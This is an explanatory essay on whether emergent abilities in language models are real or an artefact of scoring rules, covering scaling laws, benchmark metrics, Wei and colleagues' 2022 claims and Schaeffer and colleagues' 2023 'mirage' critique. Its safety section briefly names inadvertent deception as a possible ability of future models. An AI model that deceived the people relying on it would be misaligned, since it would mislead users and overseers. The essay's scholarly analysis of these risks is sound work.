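# The dispute over whether emergent abilities of language models are a mirage, and its settlement by redefinition

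## How language models are scaled and scored

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined emergent abilities as those that small models lack and larger models have. They collected dozens of cases in which models scored no better than chance until, at some size, scores rose steeply, and they argued that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from smaller models. In April 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the steepness came mainly from the researchers' choice of scoring rule. The dispute that followed was mostly about graphs plotting test scores against some measure of model size.

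### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are common words and fragments of rarer ones. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) splits the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer." into seven tokens, with "Leiden" broken into "Lei" and "den" and the full stop counted as its own token. A typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

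The model calculates those probabilities from the input text and its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, came in eight sizes, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. Training sets the parameters by having the model predict text that people have already written. At each position, the training program computes the model's probabilities and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the next token serves as the right answer.

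The program uses a measure of how bad the guess was to calculate how far to shift the parameters. The standard measure is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, a token given probability 0.9 contributes a loss of 0.105, one given 0.5 contributes 0.693, and one given 0.01 contributes 4.605. The most important point for the later dispute is that even tiny improvements lower the loss. If a model's probability for the correct token rises from 0.010 to 0.011, the model will still almost never produce that token, but its loss there falls by about 0.095.

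A probability equals e raised to the power of minus the loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) use this relation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* to connect loss with test answers. They warn that the loss researchers report for a training run is an average over all the documents, and that the loss on one answer to a particular question can be quite different, especially if nothing like the question occurred in the training text.

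### Scale and the scaling law

Researchers can scale up a language model directly by giving it more parameters (N) or training it on more tokens (D). Both increase the total amount of arithmetic in a training run, called the training compute (C), which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. The usual approximation is C ≈ 6ND. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that each token involves each parameter in roughly six operations, two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training program works out the correction. For the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs.

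Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured what all this arithmetic buys. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, as long as training data was plentiful, the loss on unseen text followed a power law in the number of parameters:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The formula gives a loss of about 4.0 nats for a model with a million parameters, 2.8 for a hundred million and 2.4 for a billion. Because the exponent is small, even large increases in size reduce the loss only modestly. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. But the gains are regular. Similar laws held for the amount of data and for compute, the trends ran over more than six orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of a break at the upper end. A laboratory could therefore train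 a few small models, extrapolate the trend, and predict roughly what loss a much larger model would reach before paying to train it.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's model Chinchilla, showed that the largest models of the time had been trained on far too little text. The best use of the compute that trained Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model with 280 billion parameters, would have been a model a quarter of the size trained on four times as many tokens. Chinchilla, built that way with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, outperformed Gopher. The paper also added a minimum loss of about 1.69 nats to the fitted formula. Scaling cannot reduce the loss below this minimum because text is never fully predictable.

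The curve stayed smooth despite this, but parameter count stopped being a reliable measure of scale, since a smaller model can now be better than a larger one. Wei and colleagues accept that no single number captures every aspect of scale, and they plot most of their graphs against training compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the power law as a local empirical model whose slope differs from one experimental setting to another, so it is not a law in the physicist's sense.

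Graphs of scale almost always have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each tenfold increase takes up the same width, because the data cover such a wide range. The abilities that Wei and colleagues list appear at anything from 8.9 × 10¹⁹ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ training FLOPs, a ratio of about 28,000. On an ordinary axis one metre wide, with Google's PaLM, the largest model, at the right-hand edge, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 would be about 12 centimetres from the left, the 13-billion-parameter version would be at 9 millimetres, and the smallest model on the list would be less than a twentieth of a millimetre from zero. A logarithmic axis spreads the models out and also suits the power law. Under that law, equal ratios of scale produce equal ratios of loss (above the floor, if there is one), so the graph is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

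The choice of axis affects what "sudden" means. Two neighbouring points on such a graph may be a factor of ten apart in compute. The two GPT-3 models just mentioned differ by a factor of about thirteen. On the metre-wide ordinary axis, a rise in score between them would stretch over more than 11 centimetres, and the long flat stretch before it would shrink to almost nothing. So a sudden gain is sudden when compute is counted in multiples. Counting this way is a convention, though a reasonable one when developers also scale in multiples.

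### Benchmarks and few-shot prompting

Most people care less about a model's cross-entropy loss than about whether it can add, translate or answer exam questions. Its score on such tasks is called downstream performance, and the scaling law for loss does not automatically apply to it. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that while average loss can follow a smooth power law, performance on individual tasks may improve steadily with scale, level off or get worse.

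Researchers measure downstream performance with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers and a scoring rule, and a model's result is usually its average score over the items. Papers on emergence often use BIG-bench and MMLU. BIG-bench is a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks, including arithmetic and unscrambling words. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to mathematics. Each question has four options, so blind guessing yields 25 percent, and a score at that level is no evidence of ability. On a task where the model must write out a number, guessing yields a score close to zero.

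A model's score also depends on how the tester presents the questions. Before GPT-3, the standard method was fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on thousands of labelled examples of the task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-3, popularized few-shot prompting, in which the tester writes several solved examples into the input, followed by the new question, and the model continues the text. For addition, the prompt might be "512 + 230 = 742, 118 + 461 = 579, 3915 + 912 =". Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into GPT-3's input of 2,048 tokens. Prompting with a single example is called one-shot, and prompting with only an instruction is called zero-shot. Unlike fine-tuning, none of these prompting methods changes the model's parameters.

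This is why few-shot results became the main evidence for emergence. A fine-tuned model's score partly reflects its training on the task, whereas a few-shot score reflects what the model learned from general training on text. So if a small model fails and a large one from the same family succeeds on the same prompt, scale is the obvious candidate explanation.

### Four ways to score an answer

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, distinguishes two ways of getting an answer from a model on BIG-bench. In the generative setting, the model writes its answer freely. In the multiple-choice setting, the tester instead computes the probability that the model gives to each listed answer and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Each setting has two of the metrics at the centre of the dispute.

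A model might answer the sum in the prompt above, 3915 + 912, with 4826 when the target is 4827. Exact match is 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise, so this answer scores 0. Token edit distance is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the target, so lower is better and a perfect answer scores 0. If each digit counts as one token, the distance here is 1, because only the final 6 has to be replaced with a 7.

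Now suppose the tester offers two options instead, and the model gives probability 0.45 to the correct one and 0.55 to the wrong one. Multiple choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so this answer scores 0. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 for the correct option, so the score is (0.45 − 1)² = 0.3025. Lower is better here too. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives 0.25 as the score for always assigning a probability of 0.5, so the model in the example does slightly worse than that.

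The table compares a worse and a better model on the same two questions to show how the metrics differ. On one question, the worse model writes 1359 and the better model writes 4827. On the other, the worse model gives the correct option a probability of 0.20 and the better model gives it 0.55.

| Metric | Worse model | Model in the example | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (higher is better) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
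| Token edit distance (lower is better) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiple choice grade (higher is better) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.64 | 0.3025 | 0.2025 |

Exact match and multiple choice grade put the near miss on a level with the hopeless answer. The other two metrics separate them.

The Brier score comes in two versions. Du and colleagues add up the squared gaps over all the options, including the wrong ones. With two options, this doubles the score, so the example would score 0.605 and a fifty-fifty guess 0.5. The difference doesn't affect the argument, but scores from different papers may not be comparable.

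The 0.45 is itself a rescaled version of the probability used to compute the loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps. The model spreads its probability over its entire vocabulary, and most of it may land on continuations that are not among the options. Say the correct option gets 0.09 and the wrong one 0.11. The tester discards the remaining 0.80 and rescales, which gives 0.45 and 0.55. The tester then compares the two and awards a 1 if the correct option is higher, or a 0 if it is lower. If the probability of the wrong option drops from 0.11 to 0.08 while the correct one stays at 0.09, the grade goes from 0 to 1, although the loss on the correct answer does not change.

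Finer-grained metrics are not necessarily better. Edit distance ignores place value, so if the correct answer is 4827, it counts 9827 as only one digit off, though that answer is wrong by 5,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) compares two metrics for generated answers, exact match and token edit distance, on BIG-bench's word-unscrambling task. As the models get larger, their exact-match scores rise suddenly, while their edit-distance scores improve steadily at first and then level off. The paper argues against edit distance because it separates easy items from hard ones badly and correlates poorly with exact match, the score people probably care about in the end. This evidence comes from a single task, but the objection has some force, since someone who needs a word unscrambled has little use for one that is nearly right.

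So the same models can show either a sudden jump or a gradual rise, depending on how they are scored. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) describe the field's central dispute as whether the sudden gains come from the models or from the scoring. It is harder to say how researchers came to stop arguing about this, and whether they answered the question or replaced it with others.

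## The claim that abilities appear suddenly, 2020 to 2022

The best-known early jump was in arithmetic. In 2020 Brown and colleagues wrote ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each, ran all eight sizes of GPT-3 on them, and scored the answers by exact match.

| GPT-3 parameters | Three-digit addition (% correct) | Cycled letters (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15 | 4.63 |
| 350 million | 0.45 | 9.27 |
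| 760 million | 0.30 | 10.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55 | 14.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75 | 16.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90 | 21.9 |
| 13 billion | 8.40 | 27.7 |
| 175 billion | 80.4 | 37.9 |

The right-hand column comes from a word puzzle in the same paper, in which the model sees "lyinevitab" and must write "inevitably". Those scores climb steadily, and Brown and colleagues report fairly smooth scaling on most of their tasks. Both columns count only fully correct answers, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't always produce a jump.

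The largest model did not appear to have memorized the sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. The model's wrong answers often contained slips such as a forgotten carry, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. The jump in accuracy therefore looked like a new skill, though Brown and colleagues built no general theory on it.

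### Predictable loss, surprising abilities

In February 2022, a group at the AI company Anthropic, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, published the general theory in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). The paper argued that large models' loss on a broad range of text falls predictably with scale, even though their performance on a specific task can change abruptly. It compares this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write, so performance on it can shift a great deal without changing the average much.

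Ganguli and colleagues gave two examples besides GPT-3's addition. On MMLU, the Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, a little above chance, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60 percent. In a set of program-writing models from Google, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 percent at 68 billion parameters to 13 percent at 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in model size.

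The Gopher leap is much larger, but it is poor evidence of sharpness. The largest model had 280 billion parameters, while the next largest had 7.1 billion and used about a forty-third of the training compute. With no models in between, scores could have risen gradually across the gap and the graph would look the same. The two program-writing models differ in size by only a factor of two, so that rise is confined to a narrow range of sizes, but it is only seven percentage points.

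### PaLM and BIG-bench's measure of breakthroughs

In April 2022 Google presented PaLM, three models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and reported that the largest model brought discontinuous gains on some tasks. Google Research's announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, also plots the mean score over 58 BIG-bench tasks. This average rises log-linearly, which means that multiplying scale by the same factor adds about the same amount each time. The two findings are compatible because, if each task improves suddenly at a different model size, the average over many tasks will rise steadily even though hardly any single task does.

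The researchers who built BIG-bench published their own results in June and tried to put a number on sudden improvement. They proposed two measures, linearity for steady gains and "breakthroughness" for abrupt ones. According to Berti and colleagues, tasks that scored high on the second included identifying figures of speech and a modified form of arithmetic. The 2023 reanalysis of BIG-bench used such a score too, and in the form that Berti and colleagues describe, it compares the total gain with the typical step from one model to the next:

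breakthrough score = (highest score − lowest score) / median step between neighbouring models

On three-digit addition, GPT-3's total gain is 80.25 points and the median of the seven steps between model sizes is 0.25, so the breakthrough score is 321. On cycled letters, the gain is 33.27 points and the median step is 4.64, which gives a score of 7.2. An even rise across eight models would give 7. The formula clearly separates the two tasks, but the score also depends on which models are included. Adding many small models that fail raises it as effectively as a steep climb does. Without the four smallest versions of GPT-3, the score for addition drops from 321 to about 11, although the gain from 13 to 175 billion parameters is the same.

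### The definition and the list

In the same month, Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, grouped these cases under the name "emergent abilities". They call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". On a graph, performance stays near random up to some critical scale, then rises well above random. They also count a prompting or training technique as an emergent ability if it gives no benefit, or does harm, until the model is large enough.

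One of the tasks Wei and colleagues plot is BIG-bench's arithmetic task, which mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 scores close to zero until 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, until 68 billion. The two thresholds differ by about a factor of five in training compute, so even for one task there is no single critical scale. They acknowledge this and expect better data or training methods to lower the thresholds.

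On MMLU, Chinchilla's 7-billion-parameter version scores around 25 percent, like Gopher's, and its 70-billion version scores far above that. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and guessing yields 50 percent. With a single example in the prompt, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla does better than chance at any size. PaLM does at 540 billion parameters, where it scores significantly higher than at 62 billion.

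Their main list has 23 entries. The table gives about half of them, with the smallest model that showed each ability.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
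| Recognizing toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Answering truthfully where people often err (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Mapping concepts such as directions onto a text grid | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Eight-digit addition with written intermediate results | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
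| Word problems with written reasoning (chain of thought) | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Following instructions after fine-tuning | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether its own answers are true | Anthropic's model | 52 billion | 2.6 × 10²³ |

One further entry reads "many BIG-bench tasks", and an appendix sorts all 210 BIG-bench tasks. Performance rose smoothly on 58. Another 67, about a third of the total, became emergent, 25 with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 with PaLM. No model beat chance on 45, and the remaining 40 were too noisy or fitted no category. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. The emergent share was relatively low among arithmetic and mathematics tasks, the source of the most famous examples.

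Two of the paper's authors sorted the tasks by eye, because they thought that any numerical rule for "near-random" would only hide the subjectivity. Naming the elements of the periodic table is a borderline case. It is on their list of smoothly improving tasks, but Berti and colleagues give it as one of BIG-bench's examples of high breakthroughness. GPT-3's 8 percent on three-digit addition is also borderline. The table above lists it as the point of emergence, but *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, Google Research's summary of the same paper, describes multi-digit addition as flat up to 13 billion parameters and places the jump after that.

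Another weakness of the 42 PaLM tasks is that each curve has only three points, because the family has only three models. On 14 of the tasks, the first model to succeed was the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which had fewer parameters and less training compute than the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models that had failed. Something other than size must explain this, and Wei and colleagues suggest better training data, with more code and more languages, and differences in architecture. They could not test this because retraining the models to isolate each factor would have cost too much.

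### Sharpness and unpredictability

The paper claims that small models lack these abilities and large ones have them, and "thus" that nobody can predict the abilities by simply extrapolating from small models. Readers can check on the graphs whether the abilities appear sharply, though the gaps between models limit how precisely they can do so. The paper infers from this sharpness that the abilities are unpredictable.

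Wei and colleagues showed only that one simple method of forecasting fails. A forecaster who extrapolates a flat task score will predict that it stays flat, and so will miss the later rise. Extrapolating something else, such as the loss on the correct answers, might still reveal that the rise is coming.

Their best evidence of real surprise is Word in Context. When GPT-3 failed that test, Brown and colleagues suspected the model's design, which reads text only from left to right, or its training objective. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM kept the left-to-right design and succeeded at a larger scale. Experts who knew GPT-3 as well as anyone had seen performance stay flat as models grew, and they misjudged what would improve it. This is a single case, but it is evidence of a mistaken expectation, which a steep graph alone is not.

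A change can be sharp without being unpredictable, or unpredictable without being sharp. Water freezes over a very narrow range of temperature, and anyone with a thermometer knows when to expect it. A share price may drift slowly to a level that nobody foresaw. Evidence that a curve is really smooth would therefore count against sharpness but leave unpredictability open, while a successful forecast would count against unpredictability but leave sharpness open.

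### What the word "emergent" brought with it

Wei and colleagues call the jumps they report phase transitions, of which freezing is the standard example. They trace the idea that quantitative changes in a system can produce qualitative changes in its behaviour to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson was writing about explanation. As Berti and colleagues summarize him, a scientist with complete knowledge of elementary particles would still not know how large and complex collections of them behave. New properties appear at each level, from physics through chemistry and biology to psychology, and each level needs its own research.

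The language-model version of emergence keeps Anderson's warning against simple extrapolation but drops most of the rest. Anderson compared a whole with its parts, whereas Wei and colleagues compared large models with small ones and did not explain what changed inside a model at the threshold. The vocabulary borrowed from physics still suggests that something inside reorganized. A score that rises above near-random could reflect such a reorganization, or a gradual improvement that the score had not registered. *Emergence* (2025), which follows the concept from physics to computer science, credits the 2022 paper with making the phase transition "concrete and rigorous". That is generous, because the paper's definition gives no number for "near-random" or for how steep a rise must be. Later papers proposed stricter definitions.

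"Emergent" also had a second meaning in machine learning. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes in an explainer that engineers design only a network's basic structure and training procedure, so every ability it acquires is emergent in the sense of being "discovered, not designed". In that sense, the smooth rise on cycled letters is as emergent as the jump in addition. The two meanings are easy to confuse, so evidence that nobody had programmed an ability could be mistaken for evidence that it had appeared suddenly.

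### What the claimants had already conceded

The idea that the scoring rule might be responsible for the sudden jumps was published before the critics took it up. The BIG-bench researchers had compared task scores with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. They found that this log-probability improves smoothly with scale, as Wei acknowledges in a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Berti and colleagues add that BIG-bench's abrupt leaps disappeared under metrics that give partial credit.

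Wei and colleagues ran a similar check on six BIG-bench tasks that were emergent for LaMDA. Three required the model to write an answer, and three required it to choose one. Models with up to 27 billion parameters scored close to chance on all six tasks, but their cross-entropy loss on the correct answers fell as they got larger. The small models were therefore improving in a way that the task scores missed.

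Accuracy on the multiple-choice tasks depends on whether the model gives the correct option a higher probability than the others. In the smaller models, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together. At a certain scale they began to diverge, and accuracy rose from there. One of the three tasks had only 32 questions, so each answer was worth about three percentage points, and a small early gain in accuracy would have been hard to see.

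Wei and colleagues also wrote that exact match on long answers may make a build-up of small improvements look like emergence. They doubted that this explained everything, for three reasons. First, on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve bent at about the point where the error rate began to fall. Second, when they rescored three such tasks with every metric that BIG-bench provided, including ones that compare wording and give partial credit, the jump remained. Third, many of their examples were multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer to get right piece by piece.

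The last reason is weaker than the others, because picking the top option is also an all-or-nothing rule. The rescored tasks are stronger evidence, and they are hard to reconcile with BIG-bench's finding that partial credit removes the leaps. Partial credit probably removes them on some tasks but not on others. Wei and colleagues admitted that falling loss neither explained the jumps nor let them predict where the next would occur. By the summer of 2022, both sides of the later dispute could have agreed that models were improving even while their scores stayed flat, though they would have disagreed about how much that mattered.

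### Why it mattered for safety

Developers decide what to build partly based on what they can predict. Ganguli and colleagues point out that predictable loss makes training a large model something like an ordinary investment. But scaling laws don't predict which abilities the model will have. They write that the ability to add is harmless, but a harmful ability might appear at scale in the same way, absent from every smaller model and hard to anticipate.

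Suppose that three-digit addition were dangerous and that a laboratory tested the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 before training anything larger. The model would fail more than 99 times in 100, and the laboratory would reasonably conclude there was no cause for concern. The model two sizes larger would have the ability. Wei and colleagues suggest that some risks may exist only in future models, and they mention inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content as candidates. Wei's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists such risks among the field's open questions.

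Ganguli and colleagues also ran an experiment that points to a danger that can arise without a sudden jump in ability. They gave Anthropic's models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each defendant would reoffend. The models weren't built for this task, and the researchers oppose using them for it. Accuracy rose with model size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63 percent, against 66 percent for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. When the description mentioned race, that model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The corresponding figure for COMPAS was 1.92.

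A developer could have tracked this ability from small models to large ones, but only if they had thought to test for it. The safety worry therefore depends more on how unpredictable abilities are than on how sharply they appear. Sharpness affects how much warning testers get once they are looking, because they can notice a gradual rise in intermediate models.

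## The 2023 argument that the jumps come from the metric

Wei and colleagues and the BIG-bench researchers had all noticed that a model's loss can improve while its task score stays flat. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (April 2023), the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned that observation into a general explanation of the jumps. They defined an emergent ability as a sharp and unpredictable change in a model's outputs on a specific task as the model gets bigger. They argued that the models improve smoothly and that the jumps come mainly from metrics that distort this improvement. Many tests also contribute to the jumps, they argued, because they have too few items to detect the weak performance of small models.

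Schaeffer began to have doubts during a lecture on emergent abilities, according to *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. He noticed that many of the examples appeared only when researchers evaluated the models in a few particular ways.

### From loss to score

The argument assumes that within a family of models, the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows. For illustration, Schaeffer and his co-authors use a power law:

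loss = (N / c)^α

Here α is negative, so larger models have lower loss, and c is the size at which the loss would be 1 nat. Kaplan and colleagues' law for general text has this form, with α = −0.076.

Reversing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability of the correct token:

p = exp(−loss) = exp(−(N / c)^α)

Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and the tester scores it by exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability p, whatever happens with the other tokens, the chance of getting all of them right is p multiplied by itself L times:

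accuracy ≈ p^L

Token edit distance counts the errors instead. Each of the L tokens is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected number of wrong tokens is:

edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

The true distance is slightly higher, because superfluous and missing tokens count too.

The table shows this calculation for five-token answers. Its last column gives the size a model would need, relative to the model with p = 0.5, using α = −0.5 as an example.

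| p per token | Loss per token | Accuracy | Edit distance | Relative model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.001 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.031 | 2.50 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.168 | 1.50 | 3.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.590 | 0.50 | 43 |
| 0.97 | 0.030 | 0.859 | 0.15 | 518 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token from the average five-token answer, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first improvement adds only 14 percentage points to exact-match accuracy, while the second adds 42. A tester who looks only at exact match sees little improvement until the model already gets most tokens right.

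Exact match scores each answer 0 or 1, but the average score, p^L, varies smoothly, though not linearly, with p. Schaeffer and his co-authors therefore call exact match nonlinear and reserve "discontinuous" for metrics such as multiple choice grade, which changes from 0 to 1 as soon as the correct option becomes more probable than each of the others. The benchmark score jumps if this change happens on most questions at about the same model size, but climbs gradually, even under this metric, if it happens at a different size on each question.

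### Too few test items

A test can't detect an accuracy much smaller than one divided by its number of items. If a model gets each token right with probability p = 0.25, it gets about one five-token answer in a thousand right. On a test of 100 items, it will score zero about nine times out of ten, and the tester will probably conclude that it lacks the ability. On a test of 10,000 items, it would get about ten answers right on average.

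This problem affects edit distance much less. The same model gets 3.75 of the five tokens wrong on average, compared with 4.5 for random digits, and 100 items are plenty to tell these apart. Schaeffer and colleagues add that testing too few large models is a third possible cause of apparent jumps.

A test too small to detect low accuracy cannot explain GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, because Brown and colleagues used 2,000 problems and even their smallest model got a few right. Test size is a more plausible explanation for jumps on small BIG-bench tasks, such as the 32-question task that Wei and colleagues examined.

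### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and his co-authors first tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, which anyone could query through OpenAI's interface. In March 2023 four sizes were available, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

Three predictions followed from the explanation. The first was that a jump under exact match would become a gradual rise under edit distance. On targets of four or five digits, exact match produced the familiar sharp curve, while edit distance showed steady improvement on the same answers. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper, because differences in the models, the prompts or random sampling cannot explain why the curve changed when the answers did not.

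The second prediction was that a test with more problems would show some ability in the small models even under exact match. The researchers generated more problems and found that every model scored above chance, though they do not report how many they added. The third prediction concerned answer length. As the formulas imply, each additional digit multiplied accuracy by roughly the same factor, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

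Four model sizes are very few for a claim about smoothness. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and most of the climb from near-failure to success happens in that gap. The paper points out that sparse sampling can make a gradual rise look abrupt, but it can just as easily hide an abrupt rise, because any two points can be joined by a smooth line.

### Which metrics produce the jumps

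The researchers had to rely on published results for other model families, because PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla were private. They reasoned that emergent abilities should appear under any reasonable metric if they are properties of the models, but mainly under a few metrics if they are artefacts, so they calculated BIG-bench's breakthrough score for each combination of task, metric and model family. At most 5 of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench's task designers preferred showed any sign of emergence.

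A high breakthrough score only suggests that an ability is emergent, so the 2023 paper also used a list that Wei compiled by hand in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. The list contains 67 BIG-bench tasks and 51 from MMLU. In the BIG-bench annotations, emergent abilities appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and multiple choice grade and exact match accounted for more than 92 percent of cases.

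That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses the two metrics. If 92 percent of all its results came from them, real jumps in ability would be concentrated there too. Many of the other metrics have names such as "gender bias score" and "fairness", which suggests that they apply to a handful of tasks where nobody was looking for a new ability. Schaeffer and his co-authors argue that the lack of jumps under other metrics is informative because BIG-bench often scores one task by several metrics. They are right about tasks with more than one score, but comparing the metrics on only those tasks would have made a stronger case.

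The paper's appendix also weakens a defence that Wei and colleagues offered in 2022, when they rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit and still found jumps. Scores on such metrics can also change sharply. ROUGE-L-Sum, which rewards word sequences shared with reference answers, fell steeply in simulations when the error rate per token rose from 0.05 to 0.1. BLEU, another measure of overlap, combines the matches for runs of one, two, three and four words so that a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. A perfect three-word answer can therefore score zero, because it contains no run of four words. A jump that remains under metrics like these is therefore weaker evidence of a change inside the model than it first seems.

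To test metric choice directly, the researchers used LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-bench had made available. They picked tasks on which LaMDA showed an emergent ability under multiple choice grade, and when they rescored them with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

Du and colleagues dispute what this means. A model that answers at chance can still improve its Brier score by becoming less confident. On a four-option question, the score summed over the options averages 1.5 if the model always puts all the probability on option A, and 0.75 if it spreads the probability evenly. Neither strategy involves reading the question, so the score can fall from 1.5 to 0.75, possibly smoothly, without the model getting any better at the task.

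A fair comparison therefore needs the score a model would get by giving every option equal probability. LaMDA's four tasks have two, two, four and five options. Du and colleagues infer from the plotted values that Schaeffer and his co-authors divided each score by the number of options, which puts the guessing level at 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. Only the largest LaMDA model does better than that. If they have read the graph correctly, the Brier score removes the sharp bend, but the results still meet the 2022 definition of an emergent ability, because the smaller models lack the ability and the largest one has it.

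### Making vision networks jump

If metrics create jumps, researchers should be able to produce one on purpose. Schaeffer and his co-authors tried this with image recognition and reconstruction because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported abrupt transitions in those tasks. In AIhub's 2024 interview *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, Miranda describes this as an intervention. The language-model tests replaced a harsh metric with a soft one, and the vision tests did the reverse.

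They used three kinds of network:

| Network | Task | Ordinary measure | Harsh measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Compress and rebuild photographs | Average squared error | Share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff |
| Transformer | Classify handwritten characters | Share classified correctly | Share of sequences with every character correct |
| Convolutional network | Classify handwritten digits | Share classified correctly | Share of sets with every digit correct |

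Performance improved smoothly as the networks grew under the ordinary measures, but under the harsh ones the curves looked like the published examples of emergence. The arithmetic is the same as for five-token answers. A network that classifies 90 percent of digits correctly will get all ten digits in a set right about 35 percent of the time, and one that classifies 99 percent correctly will do so about 90 percent of the time.

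This shows that a harsh metric is enough to produce a jump, but it can't show that harsh metrics produced the jumps in language models, where something else might also be happening. The autoencoder result is also rather contrived, since its designers invented the metric for the purpose and the jump appears only for particular cutoffs. Requiring a run of digits to be entirely correct is less artificial, because anyone who scans account numbers needs that. But this also weakens the mirage argument, because it makes the harsh score look less like an illusion.

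### Where the simple model fails

Schaeffer and his co-authors say in a footnote that their independence assumption is false, but defend it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. For a single question, multiplying the token probabilities doesn't require independence. When a program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, the chance of the complete correct answer is exactly the product of the chances of its tokens, each calculated given the correct tokens before it. The error comes from using one average p for every token in every question.

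Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p = 0.9 on half the questions and p = 0.5 on the other half. The average p is 0.7, so the formula gives an accuracy of 0.168 on five-token answers. The real accuracy is the average of 0.590 and 0.031, or 0.311. The paper's appendix openly substitutes the average p for the separate values and describes this step as one that "would make most mathematicians cry".

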